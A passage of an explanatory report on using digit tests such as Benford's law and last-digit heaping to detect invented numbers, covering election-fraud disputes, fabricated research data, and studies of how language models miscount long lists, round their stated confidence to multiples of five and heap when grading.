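The counties' MAD is 0.0038, which counts as close. The countries' MAD is 0.0125, which is only marginal, although their chi-square statistic is well below the 8 expected for data drawn from a Benford distribution. The two measures disagree because the MAD cut-offs are fixed, while chance makes the MAD larger in small samples. When Cano-Rodríguez simulated samples of 100 numbers in which 99% came from a Benford distribution, their MAD averaged 0.0235, far into Nigrini's "nonconformity" range. At 10,000 numbers it averaged 0.0024. For 196 numbers, chance alone should produce a MAD of about 0.017, so the countries fit better than a typical sample from a Benford distribution would.

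*Severe testing of Benford's law* (2022) deals with this by using the *excess MAD*, the amount by which the MAD exceeds its expected value for that sample size. Analysts also use the sum of the squared differences and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the observed and expected running totals. None of these measures makes up for a lack of data. According to Cano-Rodríguez, if a quarter of a data set has evenly distributed first digits instead of ones that follow Benford's law, it takes 264 numbers for the average chi-square statistic to become significant at the 5% level. With 100 numbers, the share would have to be about 39%.

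### Numbers that should not follow Benford's law

Cerqueti and Ventura (2026) warn in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* that small, artificial or constrained data sets may not follow Benford's law even when the data are genuine. The most common problem is a narrow range. Nearly all adult heights in centimetres begin with 1, for example. If a polling station has between 800 and 1,000 voters and each of two candidates gets between 45% and 55% of the vote, both totals begin with 3, 4 or 5.

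Counting tasks for language models often have the same problem. In the Oolong example, where the categories average just under ten items, the correct answers could easily include many more 9s than Benford's law predicts.

Benford's law does not fit assigned numbers, whose digits depend on how they were issued. Orders numbered from 1 to 999 have evenly distributed first digits, and *The Mathematics of Benford's Law* (2019) notes that no sequence of the form *a*, 2*a*, 3*a* and so on follows the law. Capped scores do not fit it either. If most students get between 50 and 90 in an exam marked out of 100, few marks begin with 1. The same applies to a model's verbalized confidence, which is capped at 100%.

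### Why honest two-digit numbers can look heaped

Benford's law also predicts the second digit. To get the probability that it is 0, one adds the probabilities that a number begins with 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90:

P(second digit = *d*) = Σ log10(1 + 1/(10*k* + *d*)), for *k* = 1 to 9

Under Benford's law, the second digit is 0 in 12.0% of numbers, 5 in 9.7% and 9 in 8.5%. In a two-digit whole number the second digit is also the last, so genuine two-digit numbers that follow the law don't have evenly distributed last digits. Together, 0 and 5 make up 21.6% of them, which would make Whipple's index about 108 even if nobody rounded anything. The chi-square test for even last digits would also be misleading, because with about 660 such numbers its average statistic would reach the critical value.

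The excess appears because smaller numbers are more common, and 10, the most common, is a multiple of five. The index returns to 99.7 with a range of 13 to 92, which puts each multiple of five in the middle of a group of five numbers. Longer numbers hardly need this correction, because 0 and 5 make up 20.2% of the last digits in three-digit numbers that follow Benford's law.

### How people invent numbers

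A digit test is useful only if invented numbers have different digits from genuine ones. Psychologists have studied this by asking people to write random digits. In one experiment that Beber and Scacco review, 458 students each wrote 25 digits. About 70% of them never wrote the same digit twice in a row, which would happen only 8% of the time with random digits. The students also favoured 1, 2 and 3.

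*Data fabrication* (Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman, 1995) used a task closer to fraud. Its 46 participants, including students, research scientists and administrative staff, were told to imagine that they kept the records of a state lottery, had lost some of the winning three-digit numbers and had to make up random replacements. In the 8,280 digits they produced, the order from most to least common was 1, 2, 3, 6, 4, 9, 7, 0, 8, 5. Scientific training and education made no difference to how random a person's digits were.

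Both 0 and 5 are near the bottom of that list, whereas people guessing their ages favor them. The same person might heap on these digits if asked for a quick estimate, so the ten-digit test is safer when the inventor's aim is unknown.

People also favoured different digits, so pooling numbers that many people invented can hide preferences that would be plain in each person's own numbers. Numbers from one model may be more like those from one person, but that is only an analogy.

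*Not the First Digit! Using Benford's Law to Detect Fraudulent Scientific Data* (Diekmann, 2004) reports a more realistic test using regression coefficients, which estimate how much one quantity changes when another increases by one unit. Diekmann asked students in statistics courses to invent plausible four-digit coefficients supporting the hypothesis that higher unemployment benefits lead to longer unemployment. Ten students produced 100 coefficients in one experiment, and 13 produced 130 in another. In both experiments, low first digits were the most common, and the first digits did not differ significantly from Benford's law. The second digits did differ significantly, with test statistics of 27.0 and 23.6 against a critical value of 16.9.

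In another experiment, 14 students produced 882 coefficients, enough to test each person separately. Three students failed the test on first digits, ten on second digits, 12 on third digits and 13 on fourth digits. The students probably chose leading digits that made the coefficient a believable size, and believable sizes turned out to be Benford-like. The need for a believable size did not guide their choice of later digits in the same way. Shao and colleagues found that open models' digit errors also resemble Benford's law, so first-digit tests may do no better with models.

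Genuine coefficients can also fail a Benford test. Diekmann collected 1,457 from a sociology journal, and their first digits differed significantly from Benford's law, mainly because 10.1% of them began with 5 instead of the expected 7.9%. The deviation was small, but an automatic test would have flagged the whole collection.

Real misconduct cases provide some evidence for last-digit tests. Beber and Scacco describe three cases in which the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees investigations of misconduct in health research, examined last digits. In each, the last digits were unevenly distributed in the suspect data but not in comparable data from the same case, and the researchers made admissions, though one later withdrew his. The agency's own staff chose to publish these cases. An appeal overturned the findings in the agency's most notorious case, which also relied partly on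 digit evidence.

In a later study, however, digit analysis did no better than chance at distinguishing 28 data sets that participants had fabricated from 21 presumably genuine ones (*Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, 2019). All the data sets were for the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of words that spell other colours. Checks on variances, effect sizes and the relationships between variables performed fairly well to excellently. A fabricator who gets the digits right, perhaps with a random number generator, may still get these other properties wrong.

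Numbers can heap without deception. Günnel and Tödter (2007), in *Does Benford's law hold in economic research and forecasting?*, found that the first and second digits of published regression results broadly followed Benford's law, but the second digits of professional forecasts of German growth and inflation had a large excess of 0s and 5s. A forecaster who writes 2.5% may have used a model and seen no point in distinguishing the result from 2.4% or 2.6%.

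### The dispute over election returns

Researchers have argued most openly about digit tests in work on elections. The central problem is the baseline, which is also a problem for numbers from a language model.

Beber and Scacco tested the last digits of vote counts. In Sweden's 2002 parliamentary election, which nobody suspected of fraud, the digits were evenly distributed across 5,976 wards. They were uneven in handwritten returns from Plateau state in Nigeria's 2003 presidential election. For the total votes cast, fewer than one in 10,000 fair counts would produce digits that uneven. The last digits were also evenly distributed in Senegal's 2000 election, which was widely considered clean, but not in its disputed 2007 election.

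The Nigerian evidence is largely an excess of 0s. When Beber and Scacco left out numbers ending in 0, the remaining digits were no longer significantly uneven. Tired officials might have produced these 0s by rounding. Beber and Scacco reply that rounded totals would usually fail to match the sum of the parties' votes, but wards with suspicious digits did not have more addition errors than others. They think that officials made up a round total and then chose party figures that added up to it. This argument is reasonable, and it relies on checking the totals against the party figures as well as on the digits.

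Deckert and colleagues criticise a different test, which compares the second digits of vote counts with Benford's law. If the law holds, those digits average 4.187. The researchers simulated fair elections between two candidates, then created fraudulent versions by moving an average of 15% of the loser's votes to the winner. With districts of varying size, the test flagged 57 of 170 candidates' results (34%) in fair elections and 68 of 170 (40%) in fraudulent ones, so a flag was hardly evidence of fraud.

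They also applied the test to Ukraine's 2004 presidential election. The November runoff was so fraudulent that the Supreme Court ordered a repeat in December, which was much cleaner. The second digits of the turnout figures averaged 4.22 in November and 4.39 in December, so the cleaner vote was further from the 4.187 expected under Benford's law. This is weak evidence, because with 755 districts chance alone typically moves the average by about 0.1, and neither average differs significantly from 4.187.

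Their example from Donetsk in 2007 shows more clearly how a limit on precinct size can produce a deviation that looks like fraud. Officials there moved votes from the Party of Regions to the Socialists, and the stolen votes made up as much as 80% of the Socialists' total but only 5% to 10% of Regions'. The Socialists' second digits averaged 4.08, close to the average Benford's law predicts, while those of Regions averaged 3.66. Much of the difference came from the size of the precincts. Where Regions won 1,000 votes or more, its second digits averaged 1.00, presumably because few precincts were big enough to give it many more than that.

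Walter Mebane, the main advocate of the second-digit test, replied in *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"* (Mebane, 2011). He agrees that a second-digit average different from 4.187 is not in itself evidence of fraud, and that the test needs a theory of how votes arise. He notes that presidential votes in Los Angeles deviated strongly in 2000 and 2004, when no reasonable person suspected massive fraud there. But he rejects the simulation by Deckert and colleagues because it builds vote counts from normal distributions, whose second digits generally don't follow Benford's law, so the test was bound to fail. He also objects that they used whole counties in Ukraine and simulated precincts of up to 20,000 voters, whereas he works with real precincts, which are much smaller.

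In Mebane's view, the expected digits should depend on circumstances such as tactical voting, and fraud would appear as a departure from that adjusted expectation. This could make the test valid in principle, but it removes much of the test's appeal, which was that an analyst needed only the vote counts.

Mebane's objections to the simulation are fair, but both sides agree that 4.187 is not a reliable baseline for honest votes. The last-digit test is better justified because its baseline holds for many different distributions. Deckert and colleagues are less critical of it, since there is a plausible explanation for why officials who make up numbers would favour certain last digits. Mebane cites Russian precinct returns with too many totals ending in 0 or 5 and with peaks in turnout at 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%.

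A last-digit test detects only some kinds of fraud. If officials move exactly 15% of one candidate's votes to another in every precinct, the new totals can have ordinary last digits.

### Which test suits which number

The choice depends mainly on how many digits the numbers have, how widely the true values spread and whether anything limits them.

| Kind of number | Suitable test | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
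| Counts with three or more digits, spread over hundreds of values | Chi-square test for even last digits, or a test of 0s and 5s if heaping is the suspicion | Honest rounding also fails |
| Two-digit counts | Whipple's index from 13 to 92, or a comparison with the last digits of the true counts | True counts may cluster on a few values |
| Amounts spread over several orders of magnitude, such as populations or sales | Benford's law, with more weight on second digits than first | Invented first digits often fit the law |
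| Calculated decimals with four significant digits | Test for even third and fourth digits | Software may drop final zeros |
| Exam marks, ratings and confidence scores | Comparison with genuine scores from the same scale | Genuine scores may heap too |
| Order numbers and postcodes | Check against the list of issued numbers | Digit patterns reflect the numbering scheme |

Comparing suspect numbers with genuine ones also helps in the other rows. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* recommends using genuine data on the same topic, because a test whose assumptions fail can produce many false alarms or miss many fabrications.

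## Do models give round numbers when they lose count?

Counting tasks make it easy to compare a model's numbers with the true ones, because a researcher can build lists of any length and know every right answer. In such experiments, models often give round numbers when they lose count in a long list and miss by a lot. But many other wrong counts are not round, and on short lists the most common wrong answer is more often 11 or 12 than 10.

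### How far models can count

Dai and Fan ran a large experiment of this kind on 205 models. They showed each model a list of identical items, normally the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. They told the models to reply with a single integer and no explanation, and gave them no tools. The lists started at one item and grew by one each time, and only an exact answer counted as right.

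Identical items are hard to count because nothing in the string shows the total so far. Even if a model records "30 so far", it has no way to mark which "a" was the thirtieth.

A model's *counting capacity* is the length beyond which most of its answers are wrong. It is not the length of the first mistake, because nearly all models slip at some point and then answer correctly for longer lists. To find the capacity, Dai and Fan try every possible cut in a model's record of right and wrong answers. For a cut after the first *k* of *n* lengths, let *c*₁ be the number of right answers up to the cut and *c*₂ the number after it, so that the shares of right answers are *p*₁ = *c*₁/*k* and *p*₂ = *c*₂/(*n* − *k*). The log-likelihood, which measures how well those two shares describe the record, is

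*c*₁ ln *p*₁ + (*k* − *c*₁) ln(1 − *p*₁) + *c*₂ ln *p*₂ + (*n* − *k* − *c*₂) ln(1 − *p*₂)

The capacity is the cut with the highest value, provided that *p*₁ is above one half and *p*₂ is below it. Suppose a model is right at every length from 1 to 40 except 23, and wrong at every length from 41 to 60 except 50. A cut at 40 has a value of −8.6, while a cut at 22, just before the first mistake, has a value of −26.3. A single success rate for the whole record has a value of −38.2. Dai and Fan accept a cut only if its value is higher than the single rate's by more than ln *n*, which is 4.1 here, so this model's capacity is 40.

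A model is very unlikely to reach a high capacity by lucky guessing. They calculated that a model that always picked at random from four numbers around the true one would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right for the majority of 49 successive lengths.

The median capacity was 50 items. The highest was 627, which Claude Opus 4 reached with reasoning on. Claude Fable 5, one of the newest models in the study, reached 317. The median rose from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those from 2026, while the amount of text that models accept grew about 80-fold. Newer models sometimes did worse. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.6 counted to 618 but Claude Opus 4.7 only to 158.

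Accuracy falls quickly once a model reaches its limit. Claude Fable 5 was right at least 80% of the time up to about 313 items and at most 20% of the time by 345. The limit also depends on how the list is formatted. Claude Sonnet 5 could count to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only to 19 when section signs (§) did.

### Round guesses

Past the limit, answers that miss by more than ten tend to be round numbers, and the same round numbers recur across many different true counts. On a plot of answers against true counts, these repeated answers form horizontal bands. A number that recurs like this is called an *attractor*.

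These answers look more like guesses than correct counts that the models then rounded, and Dai and Fan call them guesses. Rounding to the nearest ten never changes a number by more than five, so it can't explain these errors. Rounding to the nearest hundred can change a number by up to 50, but the answers would then still rise as the lists grew. Instead, they stay in the same band whatever the true count is. Because the prompt asked for an exact count, these answers are uncomputed numbers.

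The models' written reasoning gives some idea of where the round numbers come from. Dai and Fan classified the reasoning behind 697 failed attempts. In 125 of them, the model wrote out its own list or copy and stopped at a round total. Its list wasn't tied to the one in the prompt, so it had no cue for where to stop. In another 96 attempts, the model kept going past the true end. In one of these, it reached 1,000 before writing that this was "a simulation of counting to 1000" and that it still had to count the actual string.

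In 195 of the 697 attempts, the model reached its output limit or never delivered its answer. Round totals therefore account for about a quarter of the wrong answers that models actually gave. If these all ended in 0 or 5 and the other wrong answers had ordinary last digits, Whipple's index for the wrong answers would be about 200, which would be easy to detect in a batch of 200 answers. If the model got half its lists right, the index for the whole batch would be about 150, still more than three standard deviations above the 100 expected from actual counts.

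In 434 of the failed attempts, the visible reasoning did not lead to the model's answer. Right answers can also lack a visible count. Dai and Fan found 80 right answers for lists longer than a model's capacity, and 30 of them came with no actual enumeration. One model with a capacity of 132 stopped counting a longer list at 93, wrote that it would "settle on 198 as my count", and was right. Some developers also show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the model may have counted in a part that readers can't see.

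### Errors that keep the last digit

Many wrong answers differ from the true count by a fixed amount. Most of these are off by one to five items, but on lists of more than about a hundred items, some models also miss by a round number, typically 100 too many or too few, or 50 too few.

Gemini 3.7 Flash is the clearest case. Of the 47 errors it made past its limit, 32 were exactly 100 short. The last digit was right in 40 of them, compared with about five expected by chance.

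Gemini 3.7 Flash does not seem to drop a hundred while writing the final number. When Dai and Fan asked for the answer in English words, 31 of 62 errors were exactly 100 short, including a reply of "one hundred ninety-seven" for a list of 297. When they asked for separate digits, 42 of 58 errors were exactly 100 short. When they asked for only the last digit, the model was right 233 times out of 240, on lists of up to 479 items. But the model reasons before it answers, typically for about 1,800 tokens, so it may drop the hundred during that reasoning.

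A last-digit test would miss these errors, because subtracting 100 doesn't change the last digit. Adding seven items to a list and checking whether the answer rises by seven would miss them too. In a sense both results would be correct, since the model did keep track of most of the count. An answer of 197 for 297 is a bad miscount, but the model still computed it, and a digit test is meant to detect only numbers the model didn't compute.

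The experiment also shows why the baseline matters. Dai and Fan used only odd list lengths for this comparison, so perfect answers would badly fail a test for evenly distributed last digits. Whipple's index would still be 100, which indicates no heaping, because one in five odd numbers ends in 5.

Other models undercount by different amounts. When Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open model, miscounted, its most common error was to answer exactly ten too low, which also leaves the last digit unchanged. It did this in 11 of its 49 errors. GPT-5.4 never missed by exactly 50 or 100, although it was given shorter lists.

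### Favourite wrong answers on short lists

Short lists leave less room for large errors, and models that miscount them often choose numbers that aren't round. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven open models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. The items were common English words, rare words, words in other languages or random strings, and the models had to reply with one integer. All seven models are now old, but the experiment is useful because it reports which wrong numbers they chose:

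| Model | Share of answers wrong | Commonest wrong answers (share of wrong answers) | Even numbers among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 42% | 12 (29%), 14 (13%), 8 (13%) | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 29% | 12 (27%), 10 (18%), 14 (13%) | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21% | 12 (25%), 13 (23%), 10 (14%) | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 50% | 12 (19%), 8 (17%), 6 (13%) | 82% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62% | 10 (26%), 12 (13%), 11 (9%) | 64% |
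| OLMo 2 32B | 62% | 11 (25%), 14 (17%), 9 (11%) | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 11 (30%), 13 (13%), 12 (12%) | 35% |

Only Gemma's most common wrong answer was a round number. The Qwen models tended to give even numbers. On lists of common words, Qwen 2.5 32B was right every time at length 10 but only once in 20 attempts at length 11. Its average error at length 11 was +0.95, which is what one right answer and nineteen 12s would produce. Its accuracy was 75% at length 12, 25% at 13, 85% at 14 and zero at 15, where it tended to answer 14. Accuracy rose and fell as the lists got longer, so length alone can't explain the pattern.

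When Llama and OLMo miscounted lists of common words, their answers were nearly always too low (99% of the time for Llama). Llama's most common wrong answer across all the lists was 11. Whipple's index would not detect a preference for 11, and it would be a poor measure anyway over a range as narrow as 3 to 15.

Long or unusual words that split into many tokens were not the main cause. All seven models counted the random strings more accurately than the common words, even though the strings used about four times as many tokens per item.

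These preferences are distinctive enough to identify a model. A classifier choosing among the seven models was right 39% of the time when given one wrong answer and 93% of the time when given 40. Dai and Fan used the same idea to check a company that resold access to AI models. Eight of its products, labeled as various Claude models, gave identical answers at 197 or more of 210 list lengths, and the operator later confirmed that all eight used a single model. If an analyst pools answers from several models, one model's preference for 12 and another's for 11 may become harder to detect, as happens when numbers invented by different people are pooled.

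### A count inside the model that does not reach the answer

A model can give a wrong count even when its internal activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer, contain the right count. Ait Hou and colleagues tested for this with a *linear probe*, a simple formula fitted to those activations to predict the true count. When the models answered wrongly, the probes still predicted the true count in 85% to 96% of cases, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled counts.

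A probe can find information that the rest of the model does not use, so the probes' success does not show that the models had the answer in a usable form. The probes also worked only within the range of lengths in their training data. One trained on lists of up to ten items predicted about 9.9 for every longer list.

Dai and Fan probed six open models on much longer lists and found a weaker signal. Past a model's capacity, no probe recovered the exact count. In the early layers, the predicted count still rose with the true one, but more slowly than it did within capacity. This difference between short and long lists may help explain the two sorts of wrong answer. On a short list, the exact count is often available inside the model, but the model writes a nearby number that it often gives, such as 12. On a long list, only a rough estimate remains, and a round number is an easy way to express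 it. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

The term "uncomputed number" doesn't quite fit the short-list errors. If the activations encode 11 and the model writes 12, the model has done something like a count but has not reported it, which has the same effect on the reader as a guess.

Models that miscount repeated words don't always give round numbers. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appeared in a list that contained it ten times. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. Qwen 2.5 1.5B also answered 8, but its answer drifted to 10 as the lists grew longer. The two larger Qwen 2.5 models answered correctly.

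These attractors depended heavily on the format. Llama 3.2 3B gave the right answer when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words. Llama 3.2 1B still answered 8 when the words were separated by commas, but it correctly counted ten copies of the digit 1. The attractors also changed once lists passed about 30 words, and Llama 3.2 3B's answers went from 14 to values above 40. Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to late layers of the networks. He ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of zero, so the ten runs amount to one observation per prompt.

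Newer models rarely miscount short lists. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked recent models for the length of lists of up to 20 items, without letting them reason first. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 was right 96% of the time and the 9-billion version 100%, and larger models did about as well. The smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, was right 78% of the time. Each prompt included three worked examples, which may have helped. Even so, Qwen 2.5's trouble with 11 looks specific to an older generation of models, and a preference for certain wrong counts will now be easier to find on longer lists.

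### Images and video

Models that count objects in videos also favour certain numbers. For *CountVideoBench*, Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues (2026) made 2,600 short videos in which a camera turns past 5 to 50 cubes or spheres, all of one shape and colour. They showed 16 models ten frames from each video. The best model gave the exact count 27.6% of the time. Each model had its own set of preferred numbers, and its accuracy peaked at those numbers and fell sharply at neighbouring ones. A model that answers 20 whenever it sees roughly 20 cubes, for example, will score well on videos with 20 cubes and badly on those with 19 or 21. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a wider range of answers than most, but they too had local peaks.

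This is good evidence of attractors in video counting, but an attractor doesn't have to be round. The videos also don't suit an ordinary heaping test. Their true counts cluster around 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, so a model that counted every video perfectly would get a Whipple's index of 115. Its unblended ten-digit figure would be 38.5, because the true counts include many numbers ending in 8, 9 and 0 but none ending in 3 or 4. A heaping test would have to compare the models' answers with the true counts.

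Earlier video tests could hide such preferences. In the nine tests that Chapus and colleagues examined, the three most common true counts covered between 45% and 93% of the videos. If a model's most frequent answer is one of those three, its preference for that number can be mistaken for an ability to count.

Models that count objects in still images tend to report too few when there are many. In *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on pictures of 1 to 100 apples, butterflies or human figures. The average error turned negative at high counts. The best model was right 84% of the time and the worst 16%. The weaker models kept repeating a few answers regardless of the picture.

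Underestimation and heaping are different errors. A model that reports 10% too few will answer 42, 43 and 44 for pictures of 47, 48 and 49 apples, and its last digits won't show heaping. A model that answers 50 for anything between 45 and 55 heaps badly, but its average may be right. Some models make both errors, as Llama did when it undercounted lists and answered 11 too often.

Fu and colleagues' test provides little evidence of whether models heap on round numbers, because the models had to choose from a fixed set of answers. The test used 12 quantities, of which only 5 and 100 are multiples of five. If the answer options were those same 12 quantities, as the reported guessing rate of one in 12 suggests, the set-up also exaggerates the underestimation, because every wrong option for a picture of 100 objects is too low.

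With images, models may fail when they turn a quantity into a number, as they seem to with short lists. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 black stones in pictures of Go boards. At 50 stones its accuracy dropped from 100% to zero, although it could already use the numbers from 50 to 99 correctly for text. A probe could still recover the true number of stones, even at 120. The model could also judge fairly well whether a picture of more than 49 stones had as many stones as a string had characters. Pang and colleagues found a similar bottleneck in Qwen3-VL-32B, a full-sized model, on smaller boards.

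### When written reasoning helps

One might expect a model that reasons before answering to count further. For identical items, it usually doesn't. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in capacity was zero, although the typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Individual models changed a good deal:

| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
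|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Repeated tests of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so only DeepSeek's change in this table is clearly larger than this variation. Sixteen of the 77 models used up their output allowance before they reached a clear limit. When Dai and Fan gave those models four times the allowance, the median change across all 77 rose only from zero to one item.

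Reasoning helps much more when the items differ, because the model can name each one as it goes. Ait Hou and colleagues asked three of their models to write out the list before giving the total. Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B then scored about 98% to 100%, and OLMo 2 32B scored 97% or more. The benefit came from listing the items, and reasoning in general may not be enough, since R1-Distill-Qwen 32B was trained in written reasoning but still did far better on even lengths than on odd ones with the plain prompt.

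Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, tested a task closer to the shop manager's complaints. They scattered up to 20 short records through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models how many there were. Without reasoning, median accuracy in the shortest passages fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and 0% for 20. With reasoning, the models found the records one after another, and average accuracy rose by 28 to 63 percentage points in the 12 comparisons.

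Reasoning does not remove the effect of length. With five records in a passage of 1,000 tokens, a Ministral model improved from 73% to 97% when it reasoned. In passages of 20,000 tokens it improved from 17% to 70%. Shan and colleagues offer a simple explanation. If the model has a probability γ of missing each record, and the misses are independent, it will find all *N* records with probability

(1 − γ)^*N*

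A model with a 1% chance of missing each record would find all of 20 records 82% of the time and all of 50 records only 61% of the time.

A model that misses two of 50 delivery complaints will report 48. Reasoning may therefore replace round guesses with small miscounts, which a digit test can't detect. The answers would be closer to the truth, but passing the test would still not mean they were exact.

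The median capacity of 50 is also not a safe limit for a task like the manager's, because it comes from lists that contain only the item to be counted. When Dai and Fan mixed in other items, six open models that answered immediately were right only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts far below their capacities. A model that answers immediately may miscount complaints well before 50, while one that goes through them one at a time may get further.

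### Counting with code

A low counting capacity doesn't have to matter when the model can run code, because a short program can count ten thousand identical letters without error.

The program does need the right data. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a string of identical items into a tool call, without counting anything. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied it perfectly up to 420 items, then left out whole blocks, making its copies 50 to 200 items short. Claude Sonnet 5 was accurate up to 448 items, then repeated material, adding as many as 475 extra items. A program would count such a copy correctly but return the wrong total. Having the program open the original file instead of using the model's copy avoids this problem.

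A program can't easily tell which of the 400 complaints are about delivery, so the model can label each one and the program can count the labels. Any error in the total will then come from the labels.

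## When do models favour round numbers, and when do they avoid them?

When a model loses count of a long list, it often guesses a round number, even though a correct count exists. Models also give numbers when there is nothing to count, and whether they favour round ones then depends on the request. They state their confidence in an answer almost entirely in multiples of five, but instruction-tuned models seldom choose a multiple of five when asked for a random number from 1 to 100.

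### Confidence in multiples of five

Some software relies on a model's verbalized confidence, its own numerical estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. A program might accept answers marked 90 or higher and send the rest to a person. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested which numbers six models give, using 3,136 questions from a general-knowledge exam, a set of school maths problems and a collection that invites common misconceptions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number from 0 (none) to 100 (absolute certainty).

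Each model's three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its answers, and the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values.

| Model | Commonest value (share of answers) | Right when giving that value | Multiples of 5 on a 0–100 scale | Multiples of 5 on a 0–73 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85% | 94.2% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 79% | 96.5% | 82.4% |
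| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 79% | 88.7% | 71.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 76% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 83% | 92.1% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 71% | 95.3% | 82.6% |

Of the 101 values from 0 to 100, 21 are multiples of five, so an even spread would put 20.8% of answers on them. Confidence need not be spread evenly, because the models got 68% to 81% of the questions right and might reasonably give high confidence for most of their answers. But if all the answers were spread evenly from 90 to 100, only 27% would be multiples of five (three of the eleven values). Complete certainty doesn't explain the pattern either, because about 89% of Gemini's answers other than 100 also end in 0 or 5.

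The 0–73 scale tests whether the models favour round percentages or round numerals. A model that converted 90%, 95% or 100% to this scale would answer 66, 69 or 73, none of which is a multiple of five. Yet between 71.2% and 82.6% of the answers were multiples of five. On this task, at least, the models mostly wrote a round numeral directly rather than converting a round percentage.

Dai and Wang also tried a scale that ended at 97, which removed the option of 100, but 85% to 94% of answers were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share was 58% to 68%, and between 8.6% and 21.2% of answers fell clearly outside the permitted range. On a scale from 60 to 100, a model that was half sure should have answered 80, but the models' answers stayed near the top. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's answers spanned little more than one point.

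The main experiment used a temperature of zero, which could exaggerate how often a model gives its most likely numbers. But at a temperature of 1, 88.1% of GPT-5.2's answers to the exam questions were still multiples of five.

### What a rounded confidence figure still contains

Heaped confidence figures still help to separate right answers from wrong ones. In Dai and Wang's data, when a right answer and a wrong answer from the same model were picked at random, the right answer had the higher confidence 74% to 88% of the time, depending on the model and counting ties as half. Confidence figures assigned at random would give 50%. But the figures are too high as probabilities, since Gemini was right on only 79% of the answers it marked 100.

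The number may reflect a real judgement, as with economists' rounded growth forecasts. Heaping is therefore weaker evidence of an uncomputed number here than when the user asked for an exact count.

The models may even do better with a coarser scale. All six, and a seventh that Dai and Wang added as a check, separated right from wrong answers more efficiently on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. The measure of efficiency, which equals 1 when confidence makes full use of the information behind a model's answers, rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. A 0–20 scale has 21 values, as many as there are multiples of five from 0 to 100, so it loses little of the detail the models were using. The models still heap on the shorter scale, though. In the two open models whose token probabilities Dai and Wang examined, multiples of five received 67%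 to 70% of the probability on the five most likely tokens, although they make up only 24% of the scale.

In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and to state its confidence. Across the whole data set, it used eight confidence values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of its ratings were 95. They found similar clustering on three other data sets, and in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whether or not the models reasoned first.

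With so few confidence values, a user has few cutoffs to choose from. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of Qwen's labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. To get above 98%, the user had to use the next cutoff, which set aside 39.7%.

The model's token probabilities contain finer distinctions than the number it writes. Merdjanovska and colleagues recover them by averaging over the digits the model might have written:

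confidence = Σ 10*d* × P(tens digit = *d*) + Σ *d* × P(units digit = *d*), for *d* = 0 to 9

Suppose the model writes 95, having given the first digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, and the second a 90% chance of being 5 and a 10% chance of being 0. The formula gives 88 + 4.5, or 92.5. If the model had given the 9 and the 5 higher probabilities, the result would be closer to 95. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true. On the film reviews, it produced 630 distinct values where the model had written eight, and a user could exceed 98% accuracy on the remaining labels by setting aside 28.1% of them.

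So two answers of 95 can come from measurably different states of the model, and the difference disappears when it writes the number.

### Grades

Models also heap when they grade. In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) asked a model to grade 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100. The grades clustered on multiples of five, and 65 was the most strongly favoured across experiments with different data sets and marking criteria. They published a chart without the underlying percentages, so the result can't be put on Whipple's scale. The study also has no human grades for the same essays, and teachers may favour multiples of five too.

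A model favours 65 when scoring an essay and 95 when scoring its own answer, so the task apparently determines the number's rough size while habit determines its last digit. Similarly, the students who invented regression coefficients for Diekmann produced believable first digits but unevenly distributed later ones.

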